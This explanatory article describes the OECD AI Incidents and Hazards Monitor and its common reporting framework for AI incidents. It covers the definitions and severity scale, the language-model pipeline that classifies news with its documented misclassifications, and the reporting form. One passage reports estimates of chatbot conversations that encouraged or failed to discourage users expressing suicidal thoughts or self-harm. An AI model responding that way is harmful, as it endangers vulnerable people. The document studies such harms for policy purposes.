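# The OECD AI Incidents Monitor and the OECD common reporting framework for AI incidents

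## How the OECD came to track AI incidents, and what it counts as one

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public website that collects news reports of harm, or possible harm, involving artificial intelligence. The common reporting framework for AI incidents is a list of 29 criteria that a report of such an event should cover. Both come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries that produces statistics, policy advice and non-binding standards for governments. AIM went online in 2023 as the AI Incidents Monitor, and the framework followed in February 2025. The OECD's definitions of "AI incident" and "AI hazard" determine both what the website counts and what a person using the framework has to report.

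### The OECD, GPAI and the expert group

In May 2019, OECD member countries adopted the AI Principles, the organisation's main instrument on AI, which it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. In 2020 the OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) to help governments put the principles into practice. The observatory keeps a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries and hosts the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM).

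The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including the United States, India, Japan and the European Union. The OECD hosted it from the start, but GPAI had its own governance. By early 2024, according to an OECD (2024) concept note, its members had to either keep that governance and move the secretariat out of the OECD or form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the joint partnership on 7 March 2024. The OECD (2024) and GPAI announced it at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July, with 44 countries taking part. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 countries and the European Union as members. China is not a member, although OECD papers call the framework a "global benchmark".

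The merger changed who approves the work. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the definitions on 14 March 2024, before the merger. GPAI approved the framework by written procedure on 13 December 2024 (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The framework therefore has the backing of several countries outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and Singapore.

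Neither body drafted the texts. OECD officials did, chiefly Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, on the basis of discussions in the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents. This informal group dates from January 2023 and, according to the OECD, meets online every four to five weeks. It had four co-chairs during the work on the framework:

- Irina Orssich, who headed the AI policy sector at the European Commission
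- Elham Tabassi, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- Mark Latonero, who moved from the White House science office to the US AI Safety Institute while the work was under way
- Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia

Two of the four worked for the US government and one for the European Commission, which had proposed the EU's AI Act. Grobelnik also helped build the monitor. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, by Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, describes it as a system designed and developed in collaboration with the OECD. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy, supports the monitor, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

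### From an "incident tracker" to a reporting framework

Before the expert group existed, the OECD took part in an industry dialogue in Singapore on 29 March 2022 about what it then called a Global AI Incident Tracker. Google, Microsoft, the ride-hailing company Grab, Mastercard, several banks and the operator of Changi Airport sent people. Two smaller workshops on a deliberately rough "strawman" definition of an AI incident followed on 19 July and 11 August. The participants included the European Commission, NIST and the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate public collection whose entries human editors review.

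*Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) summarises those first consultations, and several of the concerns participants raised have lasted. Participants thought the causal chain behind an AI incident might be hard to prove, and they wanted guidance on the difference between causing an incident, nearly causing one and contributing to one. Near misses, in which nobody is harmed, are some of the most useful events to learn from, but participants feared that compulsory reporting would make companies less willing to report them voluntarily.

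In November 2022 OECD staff took a concept note to the organisation's Working Party on AI Governance, and two months later the expert group started work. Its conceptual workstream was to write definitions and a common reporting framework, while its applied workstream was to build AIM and use it to track real events, providing what the OECD calls a "reality check" on the definitions.

The first results were the stocktaking paper, which the OECD (2023) published on 27 October 2023, and the beta version of AIM, which probably came out in late October or early November. The OECD wrote in its announcement of the monitor that the paper had come out "this week". Digital Watch's *OECD releases AI Incidents Monitor to address AI challenges with evidence-based policies* places the monitor's release shortly after the G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October.

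The definitions paper followed on 6 May 2024 and the framework on 28 February 2025. The OECD has since added "and Hazards" to the monitor's name. It has also begun to publish research from the data, including *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* on 16 February 2026.

### The case for settling definitions first

The OECD's argument is mostly about timing, because governments were about to write their own reporting rules for AI. If each defined an incident in its own way, officials could not later exchange, compare or add up the reports. The OECD calls the ability to do this interoperability. In the framework paper, Perset and colleagues call alignment urgent because "a retroactive approach would prove costly and inefficient". They want regulators and companies to be able to read about failures abroad, so that they have a chance to prevent the same failures at home.

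This is plausible, but the OECD asserts the cost of late alignment without estimating it. The timing is a bigger problem. The expert group's page singles out the EU's AI Act as a scheme that common terms should precede. But the European Parliament adopted the Act, including its definition of "serious incident", on 13 March 2024, one day before the OECD committee approved its definitions. The framework followed almost a year later.

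The OECD borrowed its definition of a serious AI incident from the EU AI Act, the most prominent reporting law of the period. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) states that its definition aligns with the one in the Act, and it reprints the Act's wording in an annex. The argument for moving early therefore applies better to the many countries that had not yet legislated.

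### Incident and hazard

Everything on the OECD's scale starts from harm. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development or use of one AI system or several, or a malfunction in any of them, "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- (a) injury to people or damage to their health
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
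- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard has the same opening and lists the same four harms, but the harm has not happened. Instead, the development, use or malfunction of the system "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

The four headings are broader than they look. Perset and Aranda clarify that health includes mental health, and that hate speech and disinformation fall under human rights. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to a company's reputation. Election interference falls under (b) in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure and under (d) in the others. Misuse counts, whether intentional or not. An incident can also occur before a system is on the market, since a developer can infringe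 copyright by training a model.

The OECD counts only incidents that involve an AI system, which it defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. This excludes harm caused by ordinary software that follows fixed rules, however serious the harm. Participants in the 2022 consultations had worried about this exclusion, pointing to "smart contracts", programs that trade cryptocurrency on their own without necessarily using any recognised AI technique.

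### The severity scale

On top of incident and hazard the definitions paper builds three more serious categories.

| Level | Has harm occurred? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No | Any of the four harms could plausibly follow |
| Serious hazard | No | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow |
| Incident | Yes | Any of the four harms |
| Serious incident | Yes | A death or serious harm to health; a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of rights; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
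| Disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may strain or exceed its own means of coping |

Every disaster is also a serious incident, every serious incident is also an incident, and every serious hazard is also a hazard.

Suppose a town's waterworks uses an AI system to set the chlorine dose from sensor readings, and an engineer discovers that a dirty sensor can push the dose slightly too low. Nobody has drunk bad water, but the fault could plausibly cause upset stomachs, so it is a hazard. If the dose does drop but a technician happens to notice before the water leaves the plant, the event is a near miss, which still counts only as a hazard. The expert group at first gave near misses their own level. Perset and colleagues explain in the stocktaking paper that the experts dropped this level because nobody could say objectively how close an event had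 come to causing harm.

If the engineer finds that the fault could stop the chlorine for several days, deaths become plausible and the same fault is a serious hazard. If badly treated water reaches the taps and a dozen people are ill for a day, that is an incident. If one of them dies, it is a serious incident, even if the other eleven recover by the evening. If the outbreak fills the hospitals and the town has to ask for outside help, it is a disaster.

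Some versions of the story fit the scale awkwardly. If the utility prevents any illness by shutting off the water supply for two weeks, the shutdown is clearly an incident because it disrupts critical infrastructure. But a disruption of infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, and here the supply is restored. The shutdown could qualify as a serious incident only on other grounds, such as serious harm to the community.

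Suppose four people spend a week in hospital and survive. Perset and Aranda deliberately leave open whether this is "serious harm" to health, since each jurisdiction may define seriousness differently. The stocktaking paper explains this caution by noting that verbal descriptions of severity tend to be vague, while numerical thresholds are arbitrary and hard to apply across countries, because the same sum in dollars means different things in different economies. That is a fair point, but it means two countries can both adopt the OECD's scale and still classify the harm to these four patients at different levels, which is the sort of mismatch the common definitions were meant to prevent.

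### How far "indirectly" and "plausibly" reach

Most of the breadth in these definitions comes from two short phrases. The 2022 working definition covered events in which an AI system "caused" harm. The final text uses "directly or indirectly leads to", the same words as in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Neither the definition nor its clarifications limit how long the causal chain may be or how much the system must contribute. The waterworks case would arguably count even if the system had only recommended the low dose and a tired operator had approved it. It would arguably also count if the system had nothing to do with the chlorine, but a chatbot had drafted the maintenance plan that let the sensor get dirty a year earlier.

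A stricter definition would exclude cases that almost anyone would want to include. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who gave 830,000 euros to fraudsters after deepfake videos and AI-generated images convinced her that she was in contact with Brad Pitt. The software did not malfunction, and people took her money, but the case is an incident because misuse is a form of use and financial loss is a harm to property. The same broad definition also covers much vaguer harms. When the OECD launched AIM in 2023, before the definitions were final, it gave rising unemployment as AI takes over skilled jobs as an example of an outcome that the term covers. A round of layoffs could count as an AI incident if "indirectly" and "harm to communities" are read broadly enough.

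"Could plausibly lead to" is looser still, because it sets no probability or time limit. The stocktaking paper had suggested that a serious hazard should require a "high probability" of a serious incident, but the final definition requires only plausibility. A "circumstance" can be a hazard even if nothing has happened. In the stocktaking paper, Perset and colleagues give two examples of possible hazards: poor training data, and a system's ability to draw inferences without human review. If these examples are read literally, a large share of the AI systems now in use would count as hazards.

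It also blurs the line between a hazard and a serious hazard. Almost any fault in a town's water treatment could kill someone, given enough bad luck. The engineer who classifies the dirty sensor as an ordinary hazard is applying a cut-off that the text does not contain. Whoever classifies hazards has to supply one, which would be a company or a regulator in a national scheme and is a language model reading the news in AIM. Two classifiers could both follow the definition and still count very different numbers of hazards. Counts of incidents should vary less because some harm must have occurred, though deciding how much of it to attribute to the AI still takes judgment.

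## How the monitor finds incidents in the news, and how far its data can be trusted

AIM uses software to classify events in the news as incidents, hazards or neither. A chain of language models processes the day's AI news and generates the entries on the website. The process the OECD describes includes no human check of these entries.

### From news article to entry

The raw material comes from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into a "news event". According to the OECD, AIM has worked as follows since November 2024:

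1. AIM retrieves the news events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car".
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem to have nothing to do with an incident or hazard. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models do the same with the content of each article, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If GPT-4o called an event an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies, AIM drops the event.
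4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and labels such as country, type of harm and affected groups. It works from three articles by different outlets, favouring outlets that rank highly in their own country.
5. AIM looks for the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.
6. AIM goes on adding articles to the entry for four days. Articles that appear later are likely to end up as a separate entry.

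Step 5 finds the closest summaries by cosine similarity. A model first turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the similarity of two arrows *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per summary, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The score only produces a shortlist, because two robotaxi crashes in different cities might have nearly identical summaries. o3-mini then checks whether the summaries describe the same event.

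These checks protect the data less than they seem to. GPT-4o receives only what the small model keeps, so it cannot recover incidents that the small model wrongly discards. Voting among articles corrects random errors, but many outlets reprint the same agency story, and a model will tend to misread every copy in the same way. o3-mini writes the summary when the entry is first published, so the summary does not reflect later corrections in the press.

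### The method before November 2024

The earlier system used RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that the developers trained for this one task. The OECD's *Event Registry data* explains that software first picked out the names of companies, products and people in a sentence. RoBERTa then estimated how likely the sentence was to describe an AI incident involving a given pair of them, such as Tesla's Autopilot and a woman killed in a crash. Its training data contained 766 examples of incidents and 996 similar examples that were not incidents. In testing, 89% of the examples it flagged were incidents (its precision), and it flagged 90% of all the incidents (its recall). A second model, which sorted incidents by type of harm, scored only 57% on both measures.

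The 89% is less impressive than it sounds because 245 of the 339 test examples were real incidents. Judging by the published scores, the model wrongly flagged about 27 of the other 94. The developers deliberately chose difficult non-incidents, so the model would have done better on ordinary news, but real incidents are also far rarer there. When Grobelnik and colleagues searched the monitor for Slovenia in 2024, they found two entries. One was about Microsoft's carbon emissions, and its only link to Slovenia was an article saying that the company used more electricity than the country.

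The old system also defined incidents more loosely, including "deviations from expected performance", and treated simple statistical credit scoring as AI, so counts from before and after November 2024 measure different things. The OECD is re-annotating the older entries with the new method to make them consistent, and this seems to have removed many of them. Grobelnik and colleagues reported 12,883 entries at the end of August 2024. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 14,530 in the spring of 2026, a net gain of fewer than three a day. This is well below any rate the OECD gives for new entries.

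### Ten entries a day, or thirty?

The OECD gives two different figures on the same page for how many incidents and hazards the monitor finds each day. According to its summary table, the models analyse about 1,000 AI events a day and find around 10 incidents or hazards, but a note underneath gives an average of 30 a day. The OECD does not explain the difference, though the 30 may be events before step 5 merges them. A press summary of the OECD's 2026 study of trends in the data gives an average of 324 entries a month for 2025, or just under 11 a day, which fits the lower figure.

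The pace has since doubled to about 22 entries a day. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 16,133 entries on 30 June 2026 and about 19,660 on 6 December.

At any of these rates the models reject at least 97% of AI news events, and when real cases are this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce a database in which many entries are wrong. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 events are real incidents or hazards. The models catch all 10 but also wrongly accept 1% of the other 990, or about 10 events. About half of AIM's 20 new entries would then be wrong, even though the models classified 99% of the events correctly. If they wrongly accepted only 0.1%, about one entry in eleven would be wrong. The OECD's description of the current method gives no error rates, so the only way to get a sense of the real figure is to read the entries.

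### What the entries look like

The 20 newest entries on 30 June 2026 were 12 incidents and 8 hazards. A model also writes the reason for each label, which AIM prints under the entry.

One of the hazards was a camera system in German swimming pools that alerts lifeguards when somebody may be drowning. Nothing had gone wrong with it, but AIM listed it because it "could plausibly lead to preventing harm or, if it failed, could lead to harm". Another was a web application by Mexican students that identifies areas at risk of forest fires, listed because its use "could plausibly lead to preventing an AI Incident". AIM listed a platform for mapping disaster risks in the South Korean city of Hwaseong on similar grounds. The model used the wording of the OECD's test for a hazard but reversed its meaning, because it treated the prevention of harm as a reason to list a system.

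A fourth item listed as a hazard was a warning by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that investment in AI might be a bubble. Even according to the stated reason, the article "does not mention any AI system malfunction, misuse, or harm". A stock market crash would harm many people, but the OECD's definition requires an AI system whose development, use or malfunction could lead to the harm, and the entry doesn't include one.

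So at least four of the eight hazards were wrong. Twenty consecutive entries are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole database, but these errors are clear. The 12 incidents are more reliable, since most describe fraud, deepfakes or deaths that people attribute to social media algorithms. But one, dated 27 June 2026, concerns Samsung engineers who pasted confidential code into ChatGPT in 2023.

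The OECD seems to have noticed the problem with safety tools. By late November the stated reasons included a category called "Beneficial Use", which is not in the OECD's description of the method, and no lifeguard cameras or fire-prevention apps appeared among the newest entries. Warnings were still common. Of the 20 newest entries on 28 November, 11 were hazards, and five of those were warnings or forecasts, one each from an AI safety researcher, JP Morgan, the Bank of Japan, Germany's financial regulator and the Pope. The risks may well be real, but if five officials give speeches about the same risk, AIM can gain five hazards, so the count can rise just because people talk more about it.

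AIM also distinguishes incidents from hazards inconsistently. In early December it labelled a romance scam in Taiwan an incident even though bank staff had stopped the victim from sending any money, which makes it a near miss and therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions. In November, when the software company SAP was only considering 10,000 layoffs, AIM listed that as an incident, but in June it had listed a Finnish government plan that might displace workers as a hazard.

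AIM also fails to merge some reports of the same event. On 4 December it had separate entries on a "Bitcoin Market Crash" and a "Bitcoin Sell-Off", both about Bitcoin's price falling below $50,000 on fears that AI would break its cryptography.

### What a rising count can show

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Some shares grow, some shrink, and others fluctuate. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. For example, if reports about privacy doubled while the total tripled, a 12% share would fall to 8%.

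According to the press summary, the total rose from 92 entries a month to 324 a month in 2025. Yet the OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". This is because AI news has grown even faster. The share can fall without AI becoming any safer, since AI news also includes product launches, share prices and election speeches, and a year with many new chatbots would push the share down.

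The OECD presents these results as findings about media coverage, in which some risks are "gaining visibility relative to others". It has also changed its description of AIM on the front page, from an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources" in June 2026 to the more accurate "automated media discourse monitor" by November.

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count combines how readily people notice and report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. To separate these, they looked at US users who turn to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. A search of AIM returned 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. They then roughly estimated the actual numbers from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. Conversations with such harmful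 responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which people sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. On these estimates, chatbots did more harm in total, but the rate per conversation fell by almost half while AIM's count rose nearly tenfold. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues give their conclusion that the risk per use is falling while use grows only about a 59% chance of being right.

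### Comparison with the AI Incident Database

Mengesha and colleagues read the 77 entries for 2025 and found three individual cases. Many entries were duplicates, and others were what they call composite narratives, articles that combine several cases or test results into a story about a trend. The researchers attribute part of the duplication to the four-day window, because a suicide may return to the news when the family sues and again when the court rules.

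Running the same question on the AI Incident Database (AIID) produced 12 matches for 2025, six of them individual cases. The AIID had twice as many individual cases as AIM, despite having about a tenth as many entries overall. The comparison is a little unfair to AIM, because its entries were filtered before the search and the six AIID cases include suicidal thoughts as well as acts.

| | AIM | AIID |
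|---|---|---|
| Entries in spring 2026 | 14,530 (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards) | 1,460 incidents |
| Where they come from | News events from Event Registry | Submissions, mostly of news articles; 123 named contributors account for 4,932 of 5,866 |
| Who decides | Language models | Human editors |
| What counts | Harm, or harm that could plausibly follow | Alleged harm or near harm |
| Recent pace | About 22 entries a day | About 1 a day |

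*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents added to the AIID from February to April 2026. Many were older events that the database had missed, especially from media in languages other than English. A person searching for such cases can find them years later. AIM is much faster and covers far more of the world's news every day, so it is better for finding incidents from the past week.

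Both depend mainly on journalists, so Mengesha and colleagues expect both to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to vocal English speakers. As an example of harm that gets missed, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where people do not speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no reporter hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. They argue that because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents several times probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. That argument works for incidents once somebody has removed the false ones, but it does not work for hazards, because a count of hazards does not give a lower bound.

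Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, compared how the two collections represent workers. AIM had 600 US entries from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers as affected. The AIID had no filter for affected workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words like "hiring" and "scheduling", read the results and kept 57. The two counts are not directly comparable, because AIM's entries included threats that had not materialised, while Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. About 35% of AIM's worker entries were "future threats", compared with 25% of the whole AIM database.

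AIM's worker entries also clustered in arts and entertainment, which Ledford connects to news coverage of the Hollywood strikes. The label "workers" covered both people AI might replace and the engineers who build it. Ledford concludes that neither collection could support policy on protecting workers. The data predate the current method, so the percentages may have changed, but AIM still depends on what journalists find interesting.

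### How researchers use the data, and the OECD's replies

These problems also affect research that uses AIM data. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), a paper from Fordham University in New York, analyses 3,494 entries scraped from AIM in October 2024. It reports a "4.6-fold" increase after the release of ChatGPT, but the rise it gives, from 12.0 incidents a month to 95.9, is eightfold. It also recommends rules for particular sectors, such as compulsory audit trails for hiring algorithms. The OECD produced these entries with its old method and has been reclassifying them since.

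Other uses of AIM depend less on its counts. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) pooled AIM with other collections into 9,705 news articles and used a language model to extract what people did in response to each failure. They found explicit responses in 6,893 articles and added four categories, including legal enforcement and denial, to an existing list of countermeasures. Duplicates distort how often a response appears, but they don't affect whether it happened.

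News reports are a poor source for finding out why a system failed, no matter who classifies them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that AIM and the AIID lack activity logs and details of the system and the tools it used. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way of ranking harms by severity, finds AIM's data usable for that purpose but notes that language models, rather than experts, decide which groups an incident affected. In June 2026, AIM's "severity" field contained only "AI incident" or "AI hazard", even for the death of a 13-year-old girl in Canada, which would be a serious incident on the OECD's own scale.

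The OECD acknowledges some of this. It says the entries are likely to be only a subset of all incidents and hazards worldwide and calls them a "useful starting point". It does not independently verify what the articles report, and it warns of errors and omissions. These are fair disclaimers about journalism, but they do not cover AIM's own mistakes. For example, the articles about the lifeguards' cameras may have been accurate, but the model wrongly classified them as reporting a hazard. In 2024 Grobelnik and colleagues suggested that AIM could check whether reported incidents are true by combining independent sources, detecting fake news and having people review entries. The OECD's current description of AIM does not mention any of these checks.

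The OECD plans to add outside submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to AIM. Rulings would improve the data because a court has usually examined evidence that no reporter has seen. They also tend to arrive months or years after the event, so AIM will need a way to attach each ruling to the original entry to avoid duplicates.

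## The reporting form: 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory

In practice, the common reporting framework is a form with 29 fields, most of which offer answers to tick. The OECD wants anyone to be able to fill it in, from a scam victim to a national regulator. The form covers hazards as well as incidents.

### From 88 candidates to 29

Perset and colleagues took their candidates from four sources:

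- the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, which has 37 criteria
- the AIID, whose two classification schemes have 88 between them
- the OECD's Global Portal on Product Recalls, which uses 16 criteria to describe recalls from 47 jurisdictions
- AIM, with 27 criteria

The four sources contain 168 criteria in total, which the OECD team reduced to 88 candidates, presumably by merging those that overlapped. The team kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources, such as the country, the sector and the people affected. To fill gaps, it added another 19, including details about the submitter and figures for the harm.

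The "three out of four" rule is less independent than it looks, because three of the four sources are the OECD's own and a criterion could qualify without appearing in the fourth, the AIID. The other 19 criteria were chosen by judgement, and the paper does not explain the individual choices.

| Dimension | Examples of what it covers | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, date, country, submitter | 14 | 9 |
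| Harm details | Severity, type of harm | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | Affected groups, human rights | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | Industry, critical infrastructure | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | Training data | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | Role of the model, licence | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | Task, level of autonomy | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | Action taken, steps to reproduce | 6 | 3 |
| Total | | 88 | 29 |

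The team cut the technical criteria most heavily, keeping only four of the 25 candidates on data and the AI model. One of those four concerns the terms on which people may use the system. Most people who report an incident could not have answered the other 21, but without them the form is better suited to recording what happened than to finding out why.

### What a submitter must fill in

Seven criteria are mandatory:

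1. the title
2. a description of the incident
3. how the AI system relates to the incident
4. information about the submitter
5. supporting material, such as links or documents
6. severity
7. the type of harm

Submitters describe how the AI system relates to the incident by ticking one or more of six categories or adding their own. Three are for direct links, where the system caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have, as when fraud detection software misses a suspicious payment. The other three, for indirect links, are human error, failure to comply with the law, and "overreliance and intentional misuse". The last category oddly covers both a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a program and somebody who uses facial recognition to spy on people. An analyst would have to read the free text to tell the two apart.

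Submitters can also tick more than one level of severity. Every serious incident is also an incident, so some submitters will tick both levels and others only the higher one. A simple count of ticked boxes would therefore be misleading.

The remaining 22 criteria are optional. They include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. Making these optional is a strange choice for a form meant to make reports comparable. If 12 out of 100 reports name a particular country and 40 others leave the field blank, the true number for that country could be anything from 12 to 52. Missing dates would make trends just as uncertain.

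Matching reports is harder still. If a victim and her bank both report the same fraud but leave out the optional fields, officials have to compare descriptions and attachments to work out that it is one event. The form also has no field for an incident number. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) proposed an alternative list of 30 fields, starting with a unique number for each incident. The list also includes the application's version, which they found missing from both the AIID and AIAAIC, another public collection.

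It makes sense that the product and its developer are optional, because victims often cannot know them. There is less reason for the date and country to be optional, since most people could at least estimate them. Two of the mandatory criteria, the system's role and the severity, can be very hard to answer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 AIID incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable. But neither criterion lists "unknown" as an option, so submitters would have to write it under "other".

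### The form applied to a deepfake scam

The OECD introduced the form using the case of the woman who lost 830,000 euros to fraudsters posing as Brad Pitt. The table shows how she might have filled it in, with asterisks marking the mandatory criteria.

| Criteria | Answer | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Title,* description* | Fraudsters used deepfakes of a film star to obtain money | Victim |
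| Relation to the AI system* | Overreliance and intentional misuse | Victim |
| Submitter* | Affected stakeholder | Victim |
| Supporting material* | Messages, images, videos, bank records | Victim |
| Severity* | Incident or serious incident | Victim, but partly a guess |
| Type of harm* | Economic/property; psychological | Victim |
| Date, country | When and where the fraud began | Victim |
| Amount of harm, wrongful use, affected group | 830,000 euros; fraud; consumer | Victim |
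| Human rights, AI principles | Open to interpretation | Victim, probably with help |
| Industry, business function, critical infrastructure | No obvious answer | Unclear |
| Task, autonomy | Content generation; little or none | Victim |
| Name and version, developer or deployer | Unknown tools; the fraudsters deployed them | Developer, if it can identify its tool's output; the fraudsters |
| Breadth of deployment, usage rights | Depends on the tools | Developer, or anyone who knows which tools they were |
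| Role of the training data and the model | Unknown | Only the developer |
| Interaction of several AI systems | Unknown | Developer or investigators |
| Action taken | Authorities are trying to recover the money | Victim; only the developer for changes to the tool |
| Steps to reproduce | The prompts and settings used | Developer, if it kept records; the fraudsters |
| Additional information | How she discovered the fraud | Victim |

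The victim could complete all the mandatory criteria and about ten of the optional ones, so the form works fairly well for telling her story. The main difficulty is rating severity. Losing 830,000 euros is a disaster for most people, but the OECD has not defined "serious harm to property", so she would have to decide for herself whether her loss qualifies.

The developer's part of the form would probably stay empty. She doesn't know whose software produced the images, so nobody can ask the company, and the company can't know that its tool was involved. Even if the police traced the tool and the developer filed its own report, no shared number would link the two reports.

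The OECD's own account of the scam dates it only to "last year" and leaves out the country, the tools and the companies behind those tools. Somebody could turn that account into a valid report by adding only a link and the submitter's details.

Developers also have a reason to leave fields blank even when they know the answers. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a company's written record of harm may become evidence against it in court. McGregor, who founded the AIID, considers this a major reason why companies do not share incidents. Developers are therefore unlikely to fill in an optional field about faults in their training data.

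### What the framework does not try to do

Some of the gaps are deliberate. Perset and colleagues define the data that a report should contain, but leave the design of the web page or document to whoever collects the reports. A national authority can make more criteria mandatory, such as the date and the country. The framework adds to national reporting rules without replacing them. It gives no guidance on preventing or remedying incidents, although submitters can record the action they took.

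This flexibility probably made it easier for dozens of governments to agree. But if one country also requires the date and another the developer's name, only the original seven fields are still certain to appear in both countries' reports. The form was supposed to reduce differences in reporting, though the paper suggests, perhaps rightly, that studying them will help policymakers understand how countries perceive incidents.

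Perset and colleagues accept that some places may need further guidelines to get information about causes and remedies from people with "privileged access". In the deepfake case, the person with that access would be the developer.

### A more demanding proposal from the same winter

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published its own list of what reports should contain in *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) in January 2025, a month before the OECD. CSET designed the list for compulsory reporting but also suggests it as a template for voluntary reports. The paper uses the OECD's definition of an incident and its seven types of harm, and Heather Frase also contributed to the OECD framework.

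| | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Incidents and hazards, with near misses counted as hazards | Incidents and near misses |
| Time | Date of first known occurrence | Start and end dates |
| Severity | A level on the OECD scale, plus optional figures for the harm | Seven factors, including duration, frequency and whether the harm can be repaired |
| Technical information | Short answers about the training data and the model | System card, model card and datasheet |
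| Existing safeguards | No separate field | Safeguards and policies in place before the incident |
| Affected people | Categories such as consumers, children and workers | Details of those affected, including whether they used the system |

System cards, model cards and datasheets, in which developers describe a system, its model and its training data, would give investigators far more information than a short answer on the form. The field for existing safeguards is also a good idea, because it would show which protections had failed. In the deepfake case, an investigator could have asked what checks the bank made before it transferred the money.

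The OECD form is more detailed in other places, with separate fields for the system's autonomy, interactions between several AI systems and the steps needed to reproduce the incident. CSET lists none of these separately. The autonomy field will matter more as companies give AI agents more freedom to act.

The bigger difference is how they treat people who know very little about the system. The OECD gives everyone the same form and makes most of it optional. Dixon and Frase would give companies the full list and offer citizens a shorter version covering the incident, the AI system and the circumstances. They would also keep hazard reporting voluntary, since too many reports of mere risks could overwhelm a compulsory scheme. Having two versions seems better for a regulator, because companies would have to answer the technical questions even if victims couldn't.

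CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents and find information that nobody has when an incident is reported. Dixon and Frase compare this agency to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. A form cannot find that missing information, so the deepfake victim would have needed such an investigator, or the police, to trace the software.

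### From a form to a technical standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has turned the OECD's list into a format that computers can exchange. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (March 2026) contains a field for each of the 29 criteria. It keeps the same seven mandatory and adds a mandatory field for the version of the format. The date, the country, the product and its developer remain optional, and there is still no field for an incident number.

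The conversion also introduced errors. ETSI's list of severity levels has "incident" twice and leaves out "disaster". Its list of tasks omits "content generation", the obvious choice for a deepfake. The written instructions allow free text in both cases, but the schema for programmers does not. The schema is also missing several commas, so software cannot read it as printed. These mistakes are easy to fix, but they suggest that nobody had tried using the printed schema or filing a deepfake report with it.

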